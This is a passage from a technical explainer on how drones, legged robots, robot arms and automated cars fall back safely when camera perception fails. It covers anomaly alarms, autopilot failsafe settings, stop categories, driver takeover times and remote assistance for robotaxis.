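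The aircraft experiment tests the planner and the calibrated alarm together in a photorealistic flight simulator. A network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. In a third of the runs, darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise reduces visibility after 13 to 19 seconds. The anomaly score is an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback is to brake.

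The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed below the bound at every risk level. The false-alarm rate was near zero at a total risk of 5%, and no aircraft left the runway at 10%. The researchers calculated that over 80% of the interrupted aircraft would have failed without the fallback.

The test conditions and scoring probably helped keep the false-alarm rate low. In two-thirds of the runs, the weather stayed as clear as in the training images, so there was little to trigger the autoencoder. It might raise many more alarms on an unfamiliar runway in good weather. The researchers also counted an alarm as false only if no fault occurred at any point in the run, so an alarm ten seconds too early counted as correct if a fault followed.

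The remaining interruptions, up to a fifth, were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. The monitor learns to recognize perception faults, which don't always lead to accidents.

### What the guarantee does not cover

All of these results come from simulations. A real robot would also have to satisfy the method's assumptions, and some of them are demanding.

The measurements that remain when the camera fails must always be accurate, so they can't share a cause of failure with the camera. The recovery set must also be safe indefinitely. This assumption is reasonable for a drone in an empty field, but a car stopped in a lane meets it only if the designer ignores traffic approaching from behind.

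Calculating every state the robot might reach is practical for linear models. For nonlinear ones, such as the aircraft's, Sinha and colleagues suggest sampling a limited number of errors and disturbances and planning for those. The planner can then miss the worst combination, and the theorem no longer strictly applies.

Engineers also need examples of failures before the robot goes into service. They can record some if they know, for instance, that the robot will move from American to European runways, but not for a hazard nobody has thought of.

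Once the alarm sounds, the robot can't return to normal operation, so a single false alarm ends the trip, as does fog that clears a minute later. The calibration covers only the first fault of each trial, so it provides no evidence about how well the monitor would work after a restart.

### Keeping several fallbacks open while a slow monitor decides

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues extended the planner to handle several recovery sets and let the robot return to normal operation. Their planner, AESOP, works with their two-stage monitor. The language model in the monitor's slow stage may take up to *K* time steps to choose a fallback, and by then the robot may have passed it.

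AESOP therefore computes a separate plan for each recovery set and requires all these plans to share their first *K* steps:

$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K} \quad \text{for all fallbacks } i \text{ and } j$$

When the fast monitor raises an alarm, the robot follows the initial steps its plans share, during which every listed fallback remains possible. The plans separate only after the language model's answer is due. If the model classifies the scene as harmless, the robot resumes its task.

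The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time and the answer took up to 1.5 seconds. They counted how often the drone reached the landing area that the language model had chosen:

| Planner | Reached the chosen area |
|---|---|
| Plans a fallback only after the answer | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

In one example, the drone could still reach two grassy fields when the language model began its assessment. During the wait, the drone kept flying toward the goal under Fallback-Safe MPC, which switched its fallback to other landing areas about 5 m away. The language model then chose a field the drone could no longer reach, and the drone crashed. Fallback-Safe MPC did badly because it assumes that the alarm itself starts the fallback, so the comparison does not show that it fails with a fast monitor.

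The guarantee depends on *K* being a true upper limit on the model's delay. In the hardware tests, GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds on average, twice the limit used in the simulation. The paper leaves open which fallback the robot should choose if the answer comes too late.

In the hardware tests, the drone could also hover in a holding zone, and it flew there when other drones occupied both landing spots. AESOP protects against hazards such as a blocked landing spot, but it assumes that the robot's position and velocity are known. Fallback-Safe MPC protects against losing the position estimate.

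### Finding fallback locations during the trip

Both planners need someone to define recovery sets in advance, which is difficult for a drone that flies over a whole city. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), the robot looks for them itself, and engineers provide only general descriptions, such as "empty flat roofs". During normal flight, a vision-language model searches the camera image for matching places, and the robot stores their coordinates. Another model lists dangers to avoid, such as heat or people nearby.

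These searches are slow. On a real drone, finding places took about 6 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. After an alarm, the drone only has to plan a path to a stored place, which took 1.3 seconds on average. If it finds no safe path, it tries the next place.

This makes the method more flexible but removes the guarantee that a fallback is always within reach. A car at 24 m/s would travel 31 m during the 1.3 seconds of planning. The drone in the hardware test got its position from an external motion-capture system, so the test did not cover flight without one.

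The accuracy of the check for dangers depends heavily on the language model. Ganai and colleagues tested it on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe to approach but a person on a ladder was not. With the best of three models, the check recognized 82% of the dangerous scenes and 98% of the safe ones. With the other two, it recognized only 51% and 59% of the dangerous scenes.

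A general description of a safe place is not enough for some robots, such as a walking humanoid, which can't simply stop mid-step. Whether it is still safe depends on its balance at that moment. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) trains a network to estimate whether the robot can still recover. Under the hardest simulated pushes, the network predicted a fall an average of 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. The study concerns pushes, not perception faults, but a planner could in principle use a learned set of recoverable states like this one.

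### Resuming after an alarm

Some newer methods avoid a permanent fallback. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) also simulates a taxiing aircraft with camera-based steering. In one version, the aircraft steers by satellite positioning whenever its monitor flags an image, and otherwise by camera. In the other, which has no backup sensor, it slows down a little with each flagged image until the monitor accepts one. In two examples where the camera-based controller would have steered the aircraft off the runway, slowing down kept it on. However, the return to normal depends on the same monitor, so a single wrongly accepted image ends the slowdown.

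A vehicle can also use its remaining measurements to keep estimating its position during a short failure. *Optimization-Based System Identification and Moving Horizon Estimation Using Low-Cost Sensors* (2024) describes a test in which researchers repeatedly blinded a miniature race car's positioning system for up to 1.1 seconds at a time. The car estimated its position from its inertial sensor and wheel rotation and completed the lap. This works only for short gaps because the position error grows with time. If the speed estimate is off by 2%, the position estimate for a car moving at 24 m/s is off by about half a meter after one second and almost 5 m after ten.

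Another option is to correct the estimate and keep driving. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, a 2026 study of simulated driving, a car with uncorrected perception was unsafe in 45 of 54 scenarios. The correction made 33 of these safe. In the other 12, the network's errors did not match the error model the researchers had built from data, the same problem that the TV term describes for the alarm.

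Researchers have tested parts of this approach on real robots, but none of the hardware tests described here combined a failing perception network with a fallback planned in advance. The drones kept their position estimates, and the race car lost an external positioning signal. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) reports a similar test in another field. Its planner prepares for thruster failures, and a floating test robot still reached its target after a thruster failed, though the researchers ran each case only once.

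A robot that does resume may need a new plan. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a failure can leave a robot in a state from which the original plan can't continue. For example, a delivery drone that has landed in a field has to check that it can take off safely and has enough battery charge left for the route.

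## Fallbacks for drones, legged robots and arms

A stopped car stays in place without power, but a drone falls, a humanoid can topple onto someone, and an arm may drop what it is carrying. Designers of the other three have to know which measurements are still available when the cameras fail, and which stable states the machine can reach using them.

### What a drone knows without its cameras

A multicopter drone measures its tilt and rotation with gyroscopes and accelerometers, and its height with a barometer. Outdoors, satellite positioning usually works too, so the drone can still fly home if its vision fails, although it can't see obstacles on the way. Indoors or under a bridge, the cameras may be its only source of horizontal position.

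Without a position, a hovering drone drifts. It tries to stay level, but if its tilt estimate is off by a small angle *θ* (in radians), the rotors push it sideways with an acceleration of about *gθ*, where *g* is 9.81 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, the drift after time *t* is

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\, g\,\theta\, t^2$$

A 1-degree error moves the drone 2.1 m in 5 seconds and 8.6 m in 10 seconds. Wind adds to the drift, and no remaining sensor measures it well enough to correct it.

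### From holding position to shutting down

PX4 is open-source autopilot software for drones. The table lists its main failsafe responses for a multicopter in order of severity, based on PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*.

| Response | What the drone does | Position information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hovers in place | A valid position estimate |
| Return | Flies back to its home position | Global position and the home position |
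| Land | Comes down where it is | Local position, relative to a reference point |
| Descend | Comes down without controlling where | None |
| Terminate | Switches off all controllers and may release a parachute | None |

For most failures, PX4 first holds for a set time so that a person can notice and override the fallback. When a drone flying autonomously loses its position estimate, PX4 uses the first of Return, Land and Descend for which it has enough information, so having less information can lead to a harsher response. If a person is flying, PX4 instead switches to a mode that keeps the height steady and leaves horizontal control to the pilot.

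The PX4 autopilot declares the position lost if no sensor has measured horizontal position or speed for too long, or if its own estimate of a hovering drone's position error exceeds a threshold. That estimate may stay small if camera-based positioning drifts smoothly, and the hovering drone would then slowly drift too.

A drone with two satellite receivers can compare their positions. By default, PX4 reports a disagreement when they differ by more than 5 m horizontally or 10 m vertically, and in flight the difference has to last 2 seconds. PX4 only warns unless the operator has selected a stronger response. If the fault clears during the initial hold, the mission resumes. Once the drone has started to return or land, it continues even if the fault clears, which prevents it from switching back and forth.

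PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time drops to the time it needs to get back. This safeguard never triggers without a valid global position, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive. The drone then has only the simpler battery alarm, which does not account for the distance to home.

### Coming down blind

In Descend mode, the drone drifts with the wind as it lands. Descending from 30 m at 1 m/s takes 30 seconds, in which a 4 m/s wind can carry the drone up to 120 m. At 3 m/s it drifts at most 40 m, but it hits the ground as hard as if it had fallen from about half a meter. It could descend quickly at first and slow down near the ground, but a barometer measures height relative to the takeoff point, so on a hillside the drone also needs a downward distance sensor to tell when to slow down.

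A drone can choose a landing site only while its perception still works, so Ganai and colleagues' drone stored safe sites during normal flight. Without a position fix, a drone can fly to a stored site accurately for only seconds. If the site is 40 m away and the drone flies at 5 m/s, it must navigate by inertial sensors for 8 seconds. A speed error of 0.3 m/s and a tilt error of 1 degree could together put it about 8 m off target, which is acceptable for a large field but not for a small flat roof.

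A drone can deploy a parachute without first finding a landing site, but it can't control where it lands. Without air resistance, a 2 kg drone that falls from 40 m hits the ground at 28 m/s with about 785 joules of energy. Under a parachute, it lands at 5 m/s with 25 joules, though it may drift about 30 m in the same wind. If the parachute takes 1.5 seconds to open, the drone falls about 11 m first, so a powered descent is safer near the ground.

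PX4's *Flight Termination Configuration* explains that termination turns off the controllers and sets every output to a preset value. One of these outputs can release a parachute, but if nothing is connected to it, a multicopter falls. PX4 can check that the parachute is present and healthy, prevent the motors from starting if it isn't, and land the aircraft if the parachute fails in flight. Both this check and termination in response to most detected failures are off by default. The development version lets operators choose Terminate instead of Descend as the response to a loss of position, a setting intended for unpiloted aircraft with a parachute.

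A manual kill switch also stops the motors. The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within 5 seconds, but a drone falling from 40 m hits the ground in about 3 seconds.

Fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so one flown by PX4 that loses its position estimate circles at a constant bank angle for a set time, in case the estimate recovers, and then descends. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has a more drastic default in its *Advanced Failsafe Configuration*. If the barometer is unhealthy for 5 seconds, the aircraft immediately terminates its flight, because it can no longer confirm that it is below its altitude limit. This protects other aircraft but endangers whatever is below. The operator can instead let the aircraft continue using height from satellite positioning, with a safety margin (ArduPilot suggests 200 m).

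These configuration guides describe the intended behavior and give no measured outcomes.

### Why a legged robot can't just freeze

A legged robot measures its joint angles with encoders and its tilt and rotation with inertial sensors. Contact sensors or motor currents show which feet are on the ground. Engineers call this information about the robot's own body proprioception, and it remains available when the cameras fail.

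A motionless legged robot stays upright only if its center of mass is above the area enclosed by its supporting feet. A four-legged robot that moves one leg at a time always has three feet on the ground, which form a triangle of support. At a trot, it stands on two diagonal feet, which support it only along a line, so it tips over if it freezes in that position. Gao and colleagues warn that freezing a legged robot mid-stride may cause a fall.

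A humanoid is worse off because it is tall and has only two feet. Suppose its center of mass is 0.9 m above the ground and it loses power while leaning 5 degrees. Modeled as an inverted pendulum, it reaches a 45-degree lean in less than a second. If it weighs 80 kg, falling to the ground releases about 700 joules.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds (91 kg) and quotes a safety engineer who warns that one could fall and crush a person. Manufacturers told the newspaper they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. But the robots are only beginning to enter workplaces, and at least one factory keeps them in a plexiglass cage.

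A humanoid's safest response is usually to sit, kneel or lie down under control. It plants both feet, shifts its weight between them and bends its legs until its body rests on the ground, where it needs no power to hold itself up. If it loses balance after lowering its center of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 m, the fall releases 44% less energy and reaches less far.

Kneeling takes a legged robot 0.8 seconds if it lowers its body by 0.4 m at 0.5 m/s, plus the time to finish its current step. The learned balance monitor described earlier gives 0.58 seconds of warning, which would be too short. A robot that has lost its vision should therefore start to kneel while its balance is still good.

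The founder of Neura, a German manufacturer, told Mint that if the company's 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid detects a problem such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. He gave no test results. Dexmate, a California company, avoids the balance problem by putting its robot's arms on a wheeled base that contains the heavy battery.

Sitting down also requires suitable ground. On a staircase, a robot has nowhere to sit safely, so it may have to take several more steps without seeing the stairs.

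### Walking by feel

A robot can learn to walk without seeing the ground. If a foot touches down earlier than expected, the ground there is higher, and the controller lifts the next foot further. *SleepWalking* (2026) cites a two-legged robot that climbed real stairs this way after training on varied simulated stairs. But the robot detects obstacles only by touching them.

Walking by feel alone ignores useful camera data, so the harder problem is deciding when to trust the terrain map. Miki and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained a four-legged robot to do this in simulation. A recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, has to reconstruct the true terrain from body measurements and a map that may be incomplete, biased or noisy. The network can learn to rely less on the map and more on the legs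 when, for example, the map shows the top of tall grass as solid ground but the foot sinks through it. The researchers wrote no explicit rule for when to make this shift.

*Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) has the controller use its body measurements to select the map points that matter, which turned out to be where the feet would land next. This makes better use of the map, but the map still has to be good. *VB-Com* (2025) gives a humanoid two controllers, one with vision and one without, and switches to the blind one when poor perception disrupts the walk. For example, the robot may step into a gap it hasn't seen and then have to regain its balance.

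In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one controller that lets a small four-legged robot with a depth camera walk with or without vision. They trained a teacher that had a perfect terrain map but sometimes lost it completely, so it also learned to walk blind. A student with only the depth camera learned to imitate the teacher. The student estimates the terrain features and their uncertainty, and a gate turns its confidence in the image into a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.5, the gate replaces the terrain features with zeros until the score climbs back to 0.8.

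The gate is either fully open or fully closed because the teacher was trained only with the map fully present or entirely absent, so a half-weighted map would be unfamiliar input. The researchers also kept the gate separate from the uncertainty estimate. When the robot jumps over a gap, the edges leave the camera's view and uncertainty rises even if the image is clean. That is a bad time to discard its information about the landing.

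They tested the controller in simulation with blocked, noisy or partly erased depth images. The table shows how many of 100 runs succeeded on each terrain.

| Controller | Rough ground | Uphill | Downhill | Stairs up | Stairs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher never lost its map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind training, no gate | 96 | 79 | 84 | 73 | 91 |
| Blind training and gate | 100 | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

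Most of the benefit comes from training without the map. The gate helps further, mainly on slopes and when climbing stairs. The test images had stronger versions of the corruptions used in training, although the gate also rejected two kinds of corruption absent from training. Wang and colleagues left gaps, high platforms and beams out of this test because a blind robot can't anticipate them.

*CAP* (2026) simulated a humanoid with heavily corrupted depth images. A system that switches to blind walking succeeded on stairs in 80.6% of trials but never crossed a platform, gap or hurdle. *CAP*'s controller instead learns to reconstruct a clean depth image from the corrupted one, which lets it use the remaining information that the switch discards. It averaged 97.9% over the four terrains. The switching system had trained with only ordinary sensor noise, which may explain part of the difference.

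Reconstruction becomes dangerous if the camera stays blocked, because the network keeps predicting terrain from what it learned in training, and those predictions can be wrong on unfamiliar ground. The robot would then step without caution onto ground that isn't there. *CAP* reduces this risk by sometimes deleting or scrambling the predicted features during training, but it tests complete loss of vision only on stairs.

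None of these success rates measures whether the robot avoids people, and a robot that keeps its balance can still walk into someone it can't see. Blind walking is therefore best used for a few slow steps to level ground, where the robot can sit down.

### A safety standard for robots that need power to balance

Existing safety standards largely don't cover balancing robots in factories. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude these robots, ISO 10218 for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial settings.

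ISO 25785-1 is meant to close this gap. It applies to legged, wheeled and other robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, so its requirements could still change and nobody could yet certify a robot to it. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*.

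The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It does not apply to humanoids in homes, shops or restaurants, or to remote-controlled robots. A second part will deal with integrating the robots into particular applications.

### Three ways to stop an arm

An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over. If its cameras fail, it can still compute its hand's position relative to its base from its joint encoders, but it can't locate objects or people. Stopping is often the right response, but how the arm stops matters.

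The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Gao and colleagues summarize:

| Category | Motion | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled stop | Removed immediately |
| 1 | Controlled stop | Removed after the arm has stopped |
| 2 | Controlled stop | Stays on |

A category 0 stop is the most dependable way to end a movement because it needs no working software. But the arm may coast, and Gao and colleagues note that removing power may release a load. For example, a vacuum gripper lets go when its pump stops, unless it has a vacuum reserve, while a spring-closed gripper keeps holding. A category 0 stop also makes a humanoid fall.

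An emergency stop generally has to be category 0 or 1, except where keeping the power on prevents additional hazards. A blurred-camera alarm isn't necessarily an emergency, so a designer can often respond with a category 2 stop and reserve categories 0 and 1 for the emergency button.

A halt can also prolong harm that has already begun. If the arm has trapped someone's hand against a table, stopping ends the movement but not the pressure. A stiff controller that pushes toward a target *x* millimeters beyond the point of contact exerts a force of

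$$F = k\,x$$

where *k* is the stiffness. With 50 N/mm and a target 5 mm too far, the force stays at 250 N, about the weight of 25 kg. If the arm then removes power and its brakes close, the person may be unable to push it away. Similarly, a stopped arm may leave a spinning sander or a hot tool in contact with one spot.

Compliant holding lowers the stiffness so that the arm yields when someone pushes it. At 0.5 N/mm, the same 5 mm produces only 2.5 N. The arm also becomes less precise, and an unexpected extra load of 1 kg makes it sag by about 2 cm. The controller should therefore have an estimate of the weight the arm is carrying before it lowers the stiffness.

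An arm can detect contact without a camera by comparing its motor torques with those that its own weight and movement should require. A difference indicates an outside force. Gao and colleagues caution that torque differences at the joints don't reveal every contact. Friction may also hide a light touch.

### Retreating, holding and setting the load down

If the arm is pressing on something, it should first back away. The safest direction is usually back along the path it has just taken, because the arm has a record of that path and it was free of obstacles a moment ago. The arm can replay its joint angles slowly in reverse and stop if it senses contact. This fails if a person or object has since moved into the path. An object the arm picked up along the way can also hit something that the empty hand had passed without touching.

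Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how retreating compares with holding still. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, they let a simulated arm begin a task, then transferred control to a version of its model retrained to abandon the task. They counted how often the arm completed the task anyway and how often it caused an incident such as dropping an object.

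| Retrained to | Completed the task anyway | Caused a physical incident |
|---|---|---|
| (Not retrained) | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Avoid the task's movements, keep other skills | 11.7% | 27.5% |
| Return to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Hold still and keep the gripper as it is | 1.3% | 0% |

Training the arm only to avoid a task more than doubled the incidents, because it gave the arm nothing safe to do instead. Returning home was much better, and holding still was best. However, the comparison favors holding, because the researchers included only tasks for which they had first shown that holding was suitable. The return home was also a learned movement and did not retrace the arm's path.

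The experiment also shows that a fallback has to work when it takes over partway through a task. Some retrained versions never switched on a forbidden stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but switched it on every time when they took over halfway through.

Liu and colleagues studied forbidden tasks, not camera failures, and their retrained policy still takes camera images as input. After a perception failure, a fixed script that stops the joints and leaves the gripper command unchanged would be more dependable. The researchers used such a script to check whether a task was suitable.

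An arm can't hold an object forever, because motors heat up, batteries run down and objects slip, so it eventually has to set the object down. In Gao and colleagues' example of a carried mug, the robot needs a suitable surface and a clear path to it. After setting the mug down, the robot must check that it is stable before doing anything else.

An arm without vision could meet the first requirement by going back to where it picked up the mug. It lowers the mug slowly while measuring the force at its wrist. A 0.4 kg mug pulls down with 3.9 N, and the measured force falls toward zero as the table takes the weight. The arm opens its gripper only after this happens. If the force drops too early, something may be in the way, and the arm should lift the mug again and keep holding it. A mug half over the table's edge might pass this test and still fall.

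Careful recovery takes time even for an arm that can see. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a real arm puts down a held object that it no longer needs, then returns to a state from which it can continue its task. The median recovery took 9.7 seconds to plan and 8.8 seconds to carry out, and in the median case the arm moved no object. The delay seems worthwhile, since 5 of 100 attempts with the method ended in a collision or an emergency stop, compared with 21 of 100 without it. But the arm needs a safe way to hold any object it is carrying while it plans.

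Evidence on fallbacks for robot arms is limited. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a review of robotic manipulation, describes interventions triggered by uncertainty as immature and finds little formal support for safety in long, contact-rich tasks.

### How long can each machine stay safe without seeing?

The answer depends as much on what the machine is doing as on its type. The numbers in the table come from the examples above, and the entries without numbers are rough judgments.

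| Machine and situation | Time it can stay safe | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone without position, 5 m from a wall, tilt error 1° | Less than 8 s | Drift |
| Drone with satellite position, clear of obstacles | Minutes | Battery |
| Humanoid without power, leaning 5° | Less than 1 s | Fall |
| Legged robot walking blind | A few steps, or longer on empty, level ground | A gap, an obstacle or a person |
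| Legged robot lying on level ground | Indefinitely | Someone tripping over it |
| Arm pressing on a person | No time | Continuing injury |
| Arm holding a light object | Minutes or longer | Heat, loss of power or slipping |
| Empty arm with its brakes on | Indefinitely | Someone walking into it |

Extra space helps a drone little, because its drift grows with the square of time. A wall four times as far away only doubles the time before the drone could hit it, to about 15 seconds. A second source of position, such as a downward-facing sensor that tracks the ground, helps more, provided the same darkness or dust doesn't blind that sensor too.

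These times also determine whether a machine can wait for a person's advice. A robot lying on the floor or an arm with its brakes on can wait an hour. A drone drifting toward a wall has to act before anyone could look at its camera image, which may show nothing useful.

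## Asking a person to take over or advise

Unlike a robot arm with its brakes on, a car on the highway has to keep moving while it waits for a person, possibly relying on the same perception that made it ask. A person can help in three different roles:

| Person | What the person does | What the car has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver in the seat | Resumes steering and braking | Keep driving until the person has control |
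| Remote driver | Steers and brakes over a network | Send live images, follow commands, stop if the link fails |
| Remote assistant | Answers a question or suggests a path | Keep driving itself, and reject unsafe suggestions |

### From the alarm to steady steering

When the monitor raises an alarm, the car alerts the driver with a light, sound or vibration. The driver has to notice the alert, look at the road, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or steer, and get hands and feet to the controls. The driver may take even longer to steer steadily.

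Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request (or the appearance of the hazard) to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

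In the fog, even a typical driver would brake too late to avoid the stopped truck. Suppose the car asks the driver to take over as soon as it enters the fog, 100 m from the truck. At 24 m/s, it travels 65 m in the 2.72 seconds the driver takes to respond. The driver then brakes at 6 m/s² with 35 m left and hits the truck at about 45 km/h.

Zhang and colleagues also compared different conditions within the same studies. The rows marked with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies.

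| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual request only* | −1.41 s |

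The last row is a reason to doubt Tesla's decision to remove the chime from its "FSD Degraded" alert. At 24 m/s, a car travels 34 m in 1.41 seconds.

Drivers with a longer time budget respond later partly because they don't have to hurry, so a short takeover time doesn't mean that the driver took over well. Zhang and colleagues cite a review by Radlmayr and Bengler, who found that longer budgets came with slower but better takeovers, and who considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In another review they cite, Walch and colleagues judged 10 seconds adequate.

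Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis did not examine how well people drove after taking over. They also warn that individual drivers can be much slower than average, and that these are the drivers who crash. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution (which has a long tail of slow responses) with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, one driver in 100 needs more than 5.8 seconds and one in 1,000 needs more than 7.7 seconds. Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the spread, so a driver holding a phone is both slower and less predictable.

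Nearly all of these studies used simulators, and only five took place in a real car.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 has governed automated lane keeping at level 3 since 2021. When an unplanned event ends the conditions for automated driving, the car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects the event. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimal risk maneuver, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. During the maneuver, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure of the vehicle or the automated system, the car may start the maneuver immediately.

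Ten seconds is long enough for even the slow drivers in the example above to take over, but the car has to drive itself during that time. At 24 m/s it travels 240 m before the maneuver starts and another 72 m while braking at 4 m/s². A car approaching the end of its permitted road can plan for those 312 m, but one whose network has just misplaced a truck by 25 m can't count on driving them safely.

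The exception for severe failures therefore matters for perception. If the car in the fog starts braking at 3 m/s² when it issues the request, it stops after 96 m, just short of the truck, even if the driver never looks up. If the driver does respond, the lower speed makes taking over easier.

### When no alarm comes

A takeover request can't help with a silent failure, because no alarm triggers the request. An alarm that comes just before impact, as in some of the Tesla crashes, doesn't help either. At level 3, the system allows the driver to look away from the road, so they may not be watching when the alarm comes. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road constantly and catch what the monitor misses.

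Taking over in time is hard because the driver can't tell what the car has detected. In clear air, the car in the opening example brakes when the truck is 53 m away, and it needs 48 m to stop. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has 5 m, or 0.2 seconds, to notice that it hasn't and to brake fully. The driver has to intervene earlier, which means overriding the car many times when it was about to brake anyway.

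Fog also limits how far the driver can see. If visibility is 60 m, the truck appears only 12 m before the last point at which braking can prevent the crash. At 24 m/s, even an attentive driver has only half a second to start braking, so the driver has to notice that the car is going too fast for the fog before any truck is in sight.

Long monitoring makes these problems worse because people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. With the monitor that misses one fault per 2,000 hours of driving, someone who uses the car for an hour a day would meet a silent failure about once every five and a half years. That driver would have little reason to stay alert and no practice at responding when a failure happened.

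Experiments probably overstate how well drivers take over on the road, since simulator participants expect something to happen. The one-second improvement from the first takeover to the second suggests how much recent practice helps.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Robotaxis have no driver in the seat, so help has to come from first responders or company staff on the street, or from staff connected over a network. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent written questions about remote staff to seven companies. Most gave much the same answer as Aurora (2026), whose staff can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer, brake or accelerate them.

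Tesla is an exception. It said in its letter that remote staff may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and then drive it at up to 10 mph. This lets them move a stranded car out of a dangerous spot without waiting for someone to arrive. Waymo says it never uses remote driving, but it has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto a highway shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

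In remote assistance, the car usually starts the exchange. A Zoox car shows the assistant what its sensors detect and what it plans to do. A Waymo car may send a specific question, such as whether a road is closed. The assistant's task can be as simple as checking whether the car is clean or as complex as drawing a path around an obstacle. At May Mobility, assistants can approve maneuvers outside the car's pre-approved behavior. All three companies say their software checks the advice and can reject it. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers.

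Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the distinction between assisting a car and driving it. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that regulators should ask whether the car and its assistants are safe together. As the companies say, advising a car demands less of the network than steering it. But an incident in Austin supports Koopman's view that an assistant's error can matter as much as a driver's.

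On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the case but does not yet name a cause. There was no crash, and five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

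The car correctly stopped and asked for help, but the human's answer made the outcome worse. The software's ability to reject bad advice did not help, probably because the car had asked out of uncertainty. A designer could require a second opinion before a one-word answer lets a car leave a safe stop, although this would take more staff.

### Delay, lost connections and bad pictures

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the network delays that the companies reported. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centers and 250 to its centers in the Philippines. Motional's images take 300 milliseconds to reach the assistant, and the reply takes 80. May Mobility gave a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

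The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car moves 7.2 m at 24 m/s and 1.3 m at Tesla's limit of 10 mph. No comparable limit exists for remote assistance, where the network accounts for only a small part of the wait. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the assistant needs to look and respond. If it takes three seconds, a car at 12 m/s travels 36 m before the answer arrives. Assistance therefore can't prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says it isn't meant to.

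A slow answer can also be out of date. A cyclist may have entered the suggested path since the assistant looked at it. The car can wait for the cyclist to pass, but only if it can detect the cyclist. After a perception failure, the car may be unable to check the advice.

If the connection fails, cars from Waymo and Zoox are supposed to pull over on their own, and Aurora's trucks are supposed to leave the freeway safely. The Senate report criticizes these plans for assuming that the vehicle can reach a safe place without help. The assumption is reasonable when an otherwise working vehicle loses its network connection, but much less so when the vehicle requested help because its cameras were failing.

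The assistant also depends on those cameras. If fog has hidden a truck, the assistant may see only an empty gray road and confirm that it is clear. But people can recognize fog, glare or a smeared lens more reliably than a network trained on clear images. Asking the assistant whether the picture is good enough to drive by may therefore be more useful than asking whether the road is clear.

### The San Francisco blackout

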